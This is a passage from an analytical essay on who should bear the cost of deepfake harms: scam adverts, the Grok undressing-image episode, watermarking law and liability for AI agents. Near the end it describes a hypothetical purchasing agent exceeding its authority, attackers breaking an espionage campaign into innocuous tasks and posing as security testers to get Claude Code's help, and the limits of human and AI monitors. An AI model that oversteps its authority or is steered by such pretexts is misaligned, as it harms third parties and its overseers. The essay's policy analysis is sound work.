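| EU reform | The payment firm, in the cases the law specifies | If it left reported fraud online and a payment firm reimbursed the victim |
| Australia | Any company that failed in its duties | If it did not take reasonable steps |
| FTC request | Undecided | Undecided |

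### The argument for charging platforms

In The Point, Anya Schiffrin and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University apply Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider to scam adverts. They argue that platforms such as Meta are often best placed to prevent the harm, because they hold the complaints, can see patterns across millions of accounts and control the system that delivers the adverts. Teaching people to recognise deepfakes is a poor substitute for prevention, just as it would be for governments to expect shoppers to identify poisoned aspirin, because deepfakes are made to deceive.

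Schiffrin and Stiglitz reject the defence that there are too many adverts to check. They argue that a platform's profits grow with the number of adverts, so a company that sells billions of them can afford to examine them. This is a good answer on cost, but it doesn't address mistakes, which also grow with the number of adverts. They do not estimate the total cost of a search by platforms or compare it with the cost of a search by banks. The Chinese episode is stronger support for their case than the general argument, since it suggests that a determined team can halve the problem.

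Advertising platforms also have an advantage over hosts of ordinary posts. They already run software on each advert before showing it, and they can require paying advertisers to identify themselves. A short delay does much less damage to a sales campaign than to a conversation about the news.

### Honest advertisers, careless customers and the banks' view

A stricter search would hurt some honest businesses, especially new and small ones with no track record. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The others included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a fashion brand. Meta could tighten its rules, but tighter rules could also catch genuine clearance sales and ticket offers. Neither Meta nor a regulator has published figures on how many honest advertisers a lower threshold would block.

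The size of that problem depends on the kind of advert. Platforms can reasonably be strict about deepfake endorsements of investments, because few honest firms advertise with a politician's face and those that do can show they have permission. For cheap handbags, where h is smaller and honest sellers are common, a platform should have stronger evidence before imposing a ban.

The usual objection to reimbursement is that it makes customers careless. If a bank will repay the teacher, he may not bother to check the adviser's story. The British evidence gives little support to this so far. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the regulator sees no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious. But payment firms told Frontier Economics that this ground for rejection is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless, so the low rate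 doesn't prove that customers are careful. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and people can't rely on a guarantee they have never heard of. Its effect on caution will be easier to judge when more people know about it.

Even a customer who knows about the rule has reasons to be careful. He may lose the £100 excess or a sum above the cap, and he has to live with having been deceived. Making him bear the whole loss would give him more reason to be careful, but it wouldn't make him better able to recognise a good deepfake.

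The objection about banks is stronger. A bank sees the payment however the scam began, while a platform sees only what passes through its own service. According to figures from the regulator that Frontier Economics cites, British APP fraud in 2023 started in these places:

| Where the scam began | Share of cases | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Online platforms | 69% | 30% |
| Calls and texts | 12% | 31% |
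| Elsewhere or unknown | 19% | 39% |

Platforms accounted for only 30% of the money lost to payment scams, so a duty on them alone would miss about 70% of it. The average scam by phone or text took nearly six times as much as the average platform scam, because so many platform scams are small frauds over goods that never arrive. Reuters reported that a British regulator had linked Meta to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. That seems to be a share of cases, since it exceeds the 30% of losses linked to all platforms together. None of these figures separates paid adverts from private messages and free listings, or deepfakes from other scams.

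Banks can also check a payment against information that platforms don't have. The sending bank knows that the teacher has never invested abroad, and the receiving bank knows that a student's account has just received money from five pensioners. But both banks see only the last stage of the scam, when scammers have coached the teacher for weeks and he may lie to his own bank. Removing the advert would have protected everyone who had not yet seen it.

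The best arrangement would make payment firms and advertising platforms share the cost. Payment firms should keep reimbursing victims, who need one place to claim, and should be able to recover part of the money from a platform whenever a scam began with a paid advert, even if nobody had reported the advert. That would give platforms a reason to search for scam adverts, which the EU's rule mostly does not. To limit overblocking, a platform's share could be lower if it had verified the advertiser. The main practical difficulty is proving which advert led to which payment, so platforms would have to record who clicked on which adverts and let payment firms check claims against those records.

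### Did moving the cost reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of domestic APP scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the British rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It counted scams by payment date and included only those that victims reported within six months, so that both periods had the same time for reports to arrive.

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms for comparison and looked instead at which firms improved most. The five that had received the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some did not cut it at all. This difference would be expected if liability matters, because the first group had the most to pay. Some of it could have arisen anyway, since firms with unusually bad figures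 often improve and these firms had more basic precautions left to take. But the interviews also suggest that liability mattered. One firm said the prospect of paying led its chief executive to review its controls, and called the rule the main reason for its investment.

The gain for society is less certain than the fall in fraud. The rule cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. If it caused the whole £73 million fall in fraud, the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million. To break even, it would need to have caused between 60% and 77% of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator attributed the fall to the policy, but Frontier Economics concluded only that the rule caused at least part of it.

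Some scammers also seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, and also prevented £18 million of scams that victims have yet to report, its net effect lies between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million. But fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because AI makes convincing scams cheaper to produce. In that case, the benefit would be larger than any of these figures.

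By contrast, the banks' own figures show that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025 (UK Finance, 2026). UK Finance counts claims by the date firms close them, so its 2025 total includes investment scams from before the rule. The total also includes payments by businesses and payments abroad. When Frontier Economics counted by claim date and left out investment scams, it found that the two sets of data broadly agreed.

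Delays in scams surfacing explain less as time passes. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts APP losses at £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier (the figure matches the regulator's reimbursement total by coincidence). A scam that took 18 months to surface in that period would have happened at about the time the rule began, and most scams surface sooner. Reimbursements under the rule also reached their highest quarterly level, £72.6 million, in early 2026. So the first-year fall may not have lasted, or fraud may be growing for other reasons and would be even higher without the rule.

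The British figures are fairly good evidence that payment firms search harder when they have to pay, and weaker evidence that total fraud fell. Britain has not tried charging platforms, so the figures cannot show whether that would have prevented more fraud. The regulator plans to publish new data by the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use to reach their victims.

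## Grok and undressing tools: prevention by the maker of the generator

Banks and advertising platforms can stop a deepfake scam only after somebody has made the fake. The company behind the generator can act earlier by refusing to generate it. In the first example, one refusal could spare everyone the search for the hundred copies.

Events on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26 are a good test of this idea. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, so it could refuse requests, label the pictures Grok made and find copies of them on X.

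### Millions of images in nine days

On December 29, 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent. A user wrote an instruction such as "remove her clothes" to Grok's public account, and the account posted the altered picture publicly. Demand rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

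Several groups tried to measure how many of the images were sexual. They included AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit whose sample counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| | Method | Sexualised images | Children |
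|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | One AI model picked out women in 525,000 images, another judged whether the images were sexual, and people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days, counting only women | No estimate |
| CCDH | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images over 11 days | 12,995 in the sample, or about 3 million in all | 101 sexualised images in the sample, or about 23,000 in all |
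| AI Forensics | Analysis of more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexual |

These results are fairly consistent. AI Forensics found that 81% of the images with minimal clothing showed women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, close to Conger and colleagues' 41%. The CCDH total is higher partly because it includes men and children. Its figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

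None of the methods could detect whether the person pictured had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, and CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the totals overstate the number of wrongful images by an unknown amount. Still, many of the women plainly had not agreed, including one who wrote under a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".

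Outsiders who saw only some of Grok's images could also badly underestimate how many were sexualised. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a conservative count by the detection company Copyleaks of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on December 31. CCDH's total averages 190 sexualised images a minute over the 11 days.

### A host that already knew where the images were

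X should have found these images more easily than any host described so far. Grok's own account had posted them, so X knew where each original was. X also had the users' instructions, which often showed that they wanted a real woman undressed, while a moderator who sees only the finished picture has to guess this.

Yet 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X had removed other posts, but people could still open some of the pictures in them through direct links.

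The cost of searching can hardly explain this. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. EU law requires very large platforms to assess their services' risks every year. X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it classified the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. In early January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

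On January 8, X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The next week it said that nobody could use Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The IWF had already found that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

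xAI has also sued users whom it accuses of getting round its safeguards. Suing the person who asked for the image is fair, but it has the usual weakness that many such people are anonymous or have no money.

Regulators have moved more slowly than xAI. Several countries blocked Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Ofcom opened an investigation in January and published an update in October. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

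### What it costs to refuse

The earlier formula for total cost also applies to refusals, with requests counted instead of items searched. In an invented example, a generator receives a million requests to edit photographs, including 10,000 requests to undress a woman without her consent. Building a check costs $500,000, and running it costs a tenth of a cent per request, or $1,000 in total. The check stops 9,000 of the undressing requests and wrongly refuses 9,900 of the others, or 1%.

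A wrongful refusal usually does less damage than a wrongful removal. The user still has the original photograph and can reword the request, whereas a deleted video may have had an audience and earned money. If each wrongful refusal costs $1, the check costs $510,900 in total. If preventing an image avoids $1,000 of harm, the check covers its cost once 511 of the 9,000 refused users give up, so it would be worthwhile even if 94% of them made the image with another tool.

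The maker can also identify the harm more easily, because the generator receives the woman's photograph together with a request to undress her. Only her consent is in doubt, and the maker can refuse every such request without checking for it, because few people have a good reason to make one.

### The case for product liability

Lawsuits could give makers a reason to build such checks. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose that American courts treat generators that produce sexual deepfakes as defective products. They argue that suing users is impractical and that Section 230 protects platforms, but that neither obstacle applies to the company that made the tool.

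Their argument uses the law of design defects. A product is defectively designed if it lacks cost-effective safety measures, which is close to Hand's test. A generator would be defective if it let people make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people easily, anonymously and untraceably. A company could avoid liability by making such images traceable to their creators and by stopping users from basing them on an uploaded photograph. If a deepfake still got through reasonable safeguards, the company would not be liable.

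A victim would have to overcome several legal difficulties:

- American law has not settled whether software is a product. A federal court in Florida recently treated the AI companion app Character.AI as one.
- The company can say that the user caused the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, and who is liable even though a child pulls the trigger.
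- Courts seldom award damages for emotional harm without a physical injury, partly to avoid unlimited claims. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that the number of claimants is limited here, because each deepfake shows a particular person.

The reply about causation is convincing because no maker of image generators can now call this misuse unforeseeable. The reply about emotional harm gives courts a good reason to change their practice, but it does not show that they will.

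Victims could also claim the company's profits instead of damages. Under the narrower version of this remedy, the company gives up what it saved by leaving out the safeguards, which would be too little to change its behaviour unless victims nearly always won. A company that saves $510,900 by omitting a check, and expects to lose one case in ten, faces an expected penalty of about $51,000. The broader version takes all the profits from the unsafe product and would deter companies much more strongly.

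Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say that focusing on users is a poor way to find "cheap cost avoiders", because a company can change its tool while users cannot. They give no figures, but the Grok episode supports their argument. Once xAI decided to act, it sharply reduced the flow of public images within two weeks. But they dismiss platform liability too strongly. The Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove reported images, although it doesn't let victims claim damages from the platforms.

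They also suggest in places that traceability alone might be enough. It would deter some users and help the police, but the image would still show the woman. Barring uploaded photographs protects her better, though a tool that works only from text could still depict a celebrity whose face the model learned in training.

### General-purpose tools, open models and users who move

A dedicated undressing app has almost no lawful use, so society loses little if it disappears. Grok's editor does have lawful uses, such as repairing an old family photograph or showing a customer in a new coat. The maker of such a tool has to decide which edits to allow, and users look for wording that is only just permitted, as they did with leotards. Indicator mentions Telegram users who exchange tips on making convincing images. Checking the finished picture as well as the request would catch some of these tricks,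 but it would also lead to more wrongful refusals.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The company then cannot see or refuse their requests, or recall the copies. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a company could meet its duty by publishing the model under a licence that forbids users to remove the safeguards. Such a licence will not deter a man who is willing to commit a crime against a classmate.

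They argue more convincingly that removing safeguards takes some skill, which will stop casual users. The company can do the most before release, by leaving nude pictures out of the training data, although a skilled user can add them back by training the model further. After release, the party that can act most cheaply is more likely to be a website that distributes altered versions or an app store that sells access to them. The European Commission seems to have had this in mind when it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

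Users can also switch to another service. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that the problem on X goes much further than Grok and quotes a post advertising a tool for undressing neighbours. But the jump from 311,762 images to 4.4 million suggests that convenience matters a lot. Undressing tools existed before December 2025, and most people who used Grok this way had probably not used them. The comparison is imperfect because the totals include innocent images and Musk's posts publicized the feature.

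Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call this kind of small obstacle "friction". The invented example needed fewer than 6% of refused users to give up, and friction probably stops more than that.

### Bans in Britain, Minnesota and the European Union

In December 2025, the British government announced that it would make it a crime to create or supply AI tools designed to undress people in photographs. It planned to do this through the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. Such a ban sacrifices almost nothing of value, but it might not cover a general-purpose editor like Grok.

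Minnesota's law is broader. It took effect on August 1, 2026, and forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part the original photograph did not. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much of it. Minnesota replied that the law is narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On October 2, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals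 court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Neither ruling finally settled whether the law is constitutional.

xAI's complaint has some merit because the penalty is so large. In the invented example, the check missed 1,000 of 10,000 requests, which could cost the maker $500 million. A company facing that risk might refuse to edit any photograph that shows bare skin. A rule that excused makers with good safeguards would reduce this pressure and might be easier to defend in court.

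The EU's ban comes closer to such a rule. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

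*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a provider may sell a system in the EU if it has adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A general-purpose editor can therefore stay on the market if its maker takes reasonable care. Regulators will have to decide what counts as adequate.

The Minnesota and EU definitions would both miss many of the January pictures, because a bikini or leotard covers the intimate parts. Enforcement is a bigger weakness for now. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU in the first day or so of the ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban may work better once regulators enforce it.

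Vergnolle wonders whether Europe should have enforced its existing rules instead of adding new ones. That criticism is fair for X, which already had to assess and reduce the risks from Grok. But those duties apply only to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small undressing site.

### How marks work

A maker can also make later searches easier by marking what its generator produces. For example, the generator can attach a record to the file saying which tool made the picture and when, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record or the picture. But the record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

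A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture itself. A simple one makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, by an amount *a* too small to see, in a pattern that only the maker knows. To test a picture, a detector adds up the brightness of the pixels that the pattern would have raised and subtracts that of the others. In an unmarked picture the two sums roughly cancel. In a marked one, the difference stands out from chance by about

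a√n / σ

standard deviations, where *n* is the number of pixels and σ measures how much brightness varies across the picture. For a picture of 500 by 500 pixels with *a* = 1 and σ = 50, the result is 10. If someone crops it to a quarter of its area, the result falls to 5, which would happen by chance in only about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. This assumes that the detector can line the pattern up again after the crop. Commercial watermarks are more elaborate, partly to cope with resizing and compression.

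A determined user can still remove a watermark, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that watermarking "is not airtight". But they expect it to deter most teenagers, who make many of the sexual deepfakes of other teenagers.

Ordinary reposting may be a greater problem than deliberate removal of marks. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was artificial, and it did so in the description, where many would not look. The test used only one video and covered signed records, not watermarks, but it suggests that marking achieves little unless hosts preserve and read the marks.

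### What a mark can and cannot tell a searcher

A mark shows that a picture is synthetic but not whether it is wrongful. Suppose a host finds 20,000 marked sexual images, of which 2,000 show real women who did not consent and the rest show invented people or consenting adults. If the host deleted all of them, nine in ten removals would be mistakes. Real footage published without consent, like the GirlsDoPorn videos, carries no AI mark, so a host that relied on marks would miss it.

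A mark is more useful if the maker also keeps records. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give the example of Synthesia, a company that sells AI video tools and keeps a record of every video its customers make. If a woman reported one picture, a maker with such records could look up the others its tool had made from the same photograph and send their hashes to hosts. Hosts could then find newly generated versions, which hash matching normally misses.

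In the earlier example, ten of the hundred copies were new pictures from the same generator, and its maker could use records like these to find all ten. But an archive of people's private pictures would be a tempting target for thieves. Keeping only hashes would reduce that danger.

### Who pays for marking and who gains

The maker pays for adding the mark and running the detector, while most of the benefit goes to victims, viewers and hosts. Marking may cost very little. At a hundredth of a cent per image, marking 100 million images a month would cost $10,000. The larger cost may be lost business, because customers who want to pass off fakes as real will prefer a generator that does not mark them. A maker may therefore leave marks out even where society would gain from them.

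Hosts also benefit if makers agree on one format. A host that receives ten million uploads must run 200 million checks if each of twenty makers has its own detector, but only ten million if the makers share a format.

California's AI Transparency Act assigns the first part of the work to makers. A company whose generator has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio it produces, and offer the public a free detector for its own output. A 2025 amendment delayed the start of these duties from January to August 2, 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to look for provenance records in what users post and bars them from knowingly removing those records, which would address the failure in the Washington Post's test.

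The Californian detector must not reveal personal information about whoever made the picture. This protects ordinary users, but it means a victim cannot use the detector to trace the creator, which Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would like to be possible. She would need help from the generator's maker, and probably a court order.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. The duty began on August 2, 2026, for systems new to the market. Faisal reports that providers of older systems had until December 2, the day the ban on undressing tools took effect.

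### When a platform prefers self-disclosure

Platforms can also ask the people who post AI content to label it themselves. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that takes a share of creators' revenue and chooses between asking for these labels and relying on its detector alone. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but viewers value it less if it has an AI label. Under self-disclosure, a creator who hides AI use and gets caught also loses viewers' trust and may pay a penalty.

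A numerical example shows the creator's choice. Suppose that an AI video would earn $100 without a label and $60 with one. The detector is right 60% of the time, and getting caught reduces the $60 by a further fifth, to $48. A creator who discloses earns $60. One who conceals expects

0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $48 = $68.80

so concealing pays unless the platform adds a penalty of more than about $14.67 for those it catches.

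Wu and colleagues find that requiring creators to disclose AI use earns the platform more than detection alone only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the requirement mainly discourages creators from using AI, without attracting enough extra viewers. If AI content is very good, labels deter viewers from content that would have earned the platform money. Creators as a group always earn less under the requirement, although viewers see less unlabelled AI content.

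In the paper's title, "optimal" means most profitable for the platform, not best for society. In the model, once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit because it labels more of that content. This is a good reason not to leave marking to platforms, especially now that AI content is so much better than a few years ago. The result depends on viewers disliking the label, which may change as AI content becomes ordinary.

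The model also assumes that people post to earn money. A man who posts a deepfake to humiliate his former girlfriend has no advertising revenue to lose and can open a new account if the platform closes his. He will not label the picture himself, so any mark on it has to come from the generator.

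## AI agents at work: developer, deployer or the person harmed

The maker of an image generator can refuse a request to undress a woman in a photograph because the request itself shows that something is probably wrong. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools, are harder to police. They can do harm that nobody asked for, and their actions may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know their instructions.

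Suppose a hotel company uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent may spend up to $5,000 a week with suppliers on an approved list. One night it places 300 orders of $400 each with small sellers who are not on the list, for candles, soap and napkins that carry the hotel's name. The sellers start work. Two weeks later the company notices, cancels the orders and refuses to pay. Each seller loses $300, because nobody else wants the goods. (All the numbers about the hotel are invented.)

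Together the sellers lose $90,000, but none loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Each received one ordinary order and had no way of knowing about the other 299.

### What each party can see

The developer trained the agent's model, and the hotel company is the deployer. The tool provider is an online marketplace whose software the agent uses to place orders. The costs in the table are rough judgements, not measurements.

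| | What it can observe | Cost of looking | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's requests to the model, and similar patterns among other customers, but often not the purpose of the instructions or what happened to the orders | Low per request once a monitor is running, but higher when a flag needs explaining | Within seconds, if it checks while the model runs |
| Deployer | The instructions, the spending limit, the approved list and the bills | Almost nothing for a fixed limit, a few dollars for a person to review an order | Before the order goes out if it requires approval, otherwise when the bills arrive |
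| Tool provider | Every order the agent places through the marketplace, and any sudden jump in volume | Low per order | Before the order reaches the seller |
| Seller | One order | A phone call or an email, which is a lot for a small order | On receipt, but the order looks normal until the company refuses to pay |
| Regulator | Complaints, and any records it demands | High, because it has to investigate | Weeks or months later |

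The cheapest way to prevent this harm is a fixed limit. If the company gives the marketplace its approved list, the marketplace's software can, for a fraction of a cent, reject every order to anyone not on it. Much as in the example of the hundred copies, one party identifies what is wrong and another locates it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a similar limit on its coding agent, Claude Code, which can read files by default but must ask a person before it changes anything.

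Limits are less useful when the instructions are vague. If the company tells its agent to keep the rooms well stocked, no software can look up whether 5,000 candles is too many.

The sellers are the worst placed to search. If one order in 1,000 is unauthorised and a seller spends ten minutes confirming each order, at $20 an hour, preventing one $300 loss costs about $3,300.

The developer can see many agent actions but little of the context around each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. Anthropic could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into one task, so it judged each action in isolation. It could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. Privacy constraints prevented its staff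 from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify the actions.

A developer in that position might notice 300 orders in one night. But it would not know about the approved list unless the company had put it in the agent's instructions, and it would not learn two weeks later that the company had refused to pay. Only a developer that uses its own agents internally can see what both a developer and a deployer see, and it then has to check its own models.

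### When the user is the problem

The same 300 orders could instead come from a sham hotel company that never meant to pay and told the agent to order as much as it could. In that case, the agent is following its instructions exactly. The deployer knows about the harm but does not intend to tell anyone, so someone else has to search for it.

The best-documented case of a developer finding harm done with its AI agent involves espionage. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the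 main steps.

The group used software to divide the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its members told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Its sustained activity, rather than any individual request, eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second.

Anthropic could see activity across accounts, which became valuable once it had noticed the operation. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Each target could see only activity on its own network, so no single victim could have worked out the operation's full extent.

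But by the time Anthropic learned the most important fact, that the story about security testing was false, some of the break-ins had succeeded. It also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to the breached systems, which banning an account does not revoke. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and in its report, it doesn't say how long the operation had been running when it was detected.

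The case shows that a developer can find a campaign that nobody else could see as a whole, but not what share of such campaigns developers find. Later figures don't show that share either. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 that it found through automated safeguards and investigations, but nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them scams and fraud.

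*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. These three developers could therefore watch most of the agents, but a careful fraudster could divide the work among them so that each saw only a third of the orders.

For deliberate misuse, the developer and the marketplace should do the searching. The developer may notice the same scheme in several accounts, and the marketplace will notice a customer who never pays. The user should bear the cost if anyone can find him, which is the presumption Curl and Rozenshtein favour. But a sham company will probably have no money to pay.

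### When checking pays

An honest company usually wants to know when its agent departs from instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that an agent has more room to misread what people want when they supervise it less. How much supervision is worth the company's money depends on who bears the loss when the agent goes wrong.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this decision. Its model concerns experts who rely on an AI system's advice, such as doctors and lawyers, not agents that act on their own. But it also fits a company that can review its agent's orders before they go out.

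The model has a developer, an operator (the deployer) and an outsider who may get hurt. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its AI more accurate, and sets a price. Customers know how good the technology is in general, but can't see what this developer has spent.
2. The operator decides whether to buy the AI, which then recommends either a safe action or a risky one that pays better.
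3. The operator can pay to check the recommendation. A check catches some errors but not all.
4. The operator acts. If the risky action turns out badly, the outsider suffers a loss and the operator's reputation suffers too.

If the law makes the operator pay for the outsider's loss, the operator checks exactly when checking is worthwhile for society. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because it doesn't pay for the harm and customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but this distorts the operator's decisions. The operator often checks too little because the developer will pay for the harm.

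A simplified calculation for the hotel shows how liability affects checking. Suppose reviewing an order costs $2 and catches 80% of unauthorised orders, each of which costs a seller $300 and the company $20. If a share *e* of orders is unauthorised, a review is worth 0.8 × *e* × $320 to a company that must compensate sellers, and 0.8 × *e* × $20 to one that does not have to.

| Share of orders that are unauthorised | Value of a $2 review if the company must compensate sellers | Value if it need not |
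|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.12 | $0.32 |
| 0.5% | $1.28 | $0.08 |

When 2% of orders are unauthorised, liability makes the company do the review. At 0.5%, the company skips the review even if it is liable, and the review would not be worth its $2 cost to society either. The threshold is about 0.8%. Below it, liability still compensates the sellers but does not prevent any harm.

The developer could prevent more harm. If it reduced the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% for 1,000 customers who each place 10,000 orders a month, sellers would avoid 40,000 bad orders and $12 million in losses every month. Without liability, the developer would gain nothing from this if customers could not see the improvement.

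This reasoning leads to the paper's main result, that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the operator to check, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough. De Chiara and colleagues model an AI that is reliable some of the time and no better than a coin toss the rest. With the values they use for their graph, operator liability is better when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. Above 65%, developer liability is better because the developer's improvements are worth more than the checks, even though a liable operator would keep checking until the AI was reliable about 89% of the time.

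These percentages depend on invented values, so they don't show whether today's agents have passed the switching point. The direction of the result is more useful because it shows that a law that makes deployers responsible because agents need close supervision may become the wrong law as agents improve, and agents have been improving quickly.

Better checking can also backfire, because a developer that expects operators to catch its errors has less reason to prevent them.

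De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays if the operator checked, and the operator pays if it didn't. This leads operators to check more, sometimes only to make the developer liable. The hotel's manager could click "approve" 300 times in five minutes and say that he had reviewed everything. A court would need good records to tell whether he had.

Perhaps the paper's most practical result is that operator liability alone gives everyone the right incentives if customers can see how accurate an AI is, because operators will then pay more for a safer product. At the end of 2025, customers were far from having that information. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents. Requiring developers to publish how often their agents exceed their authority might therefore do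 as much good as a new liability rule, if somebody verifies the figures.

### Why watching an agent may fail

The model assumes that an operator willing to pay for a check can carry one out. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that people can effectively monitor agents that work faster than humans and on a much larger scale. The hotel's agent could place 300 orders in a minute. A manager who spends four minutes on each order would need 20 hours to review them all.

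Agents act quickly, which makes them hard to monitor, but some of their decisions are difficult to judge even with plenty of time, such as the choice of a new supplier. Agents can also act in ways that nobody thought to look for. Monitoring every step would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

Anthropic's data offer some support for this concern. People were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of the most complex ones. New users of Claude Code let it run without their approval of each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

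However, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programmers who have the agent open in front of them, but it is less reassuring for an agent that makes purchases at night, when its user is probably not watching.

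A second AI could monitor the first and keep up with it. Kolt calls this promising but perilous, since the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent, and people who trust it may stop checking the agent themselves. Even if the monitor caught every problem, somebody would still have to stop the order or compensate the seller.

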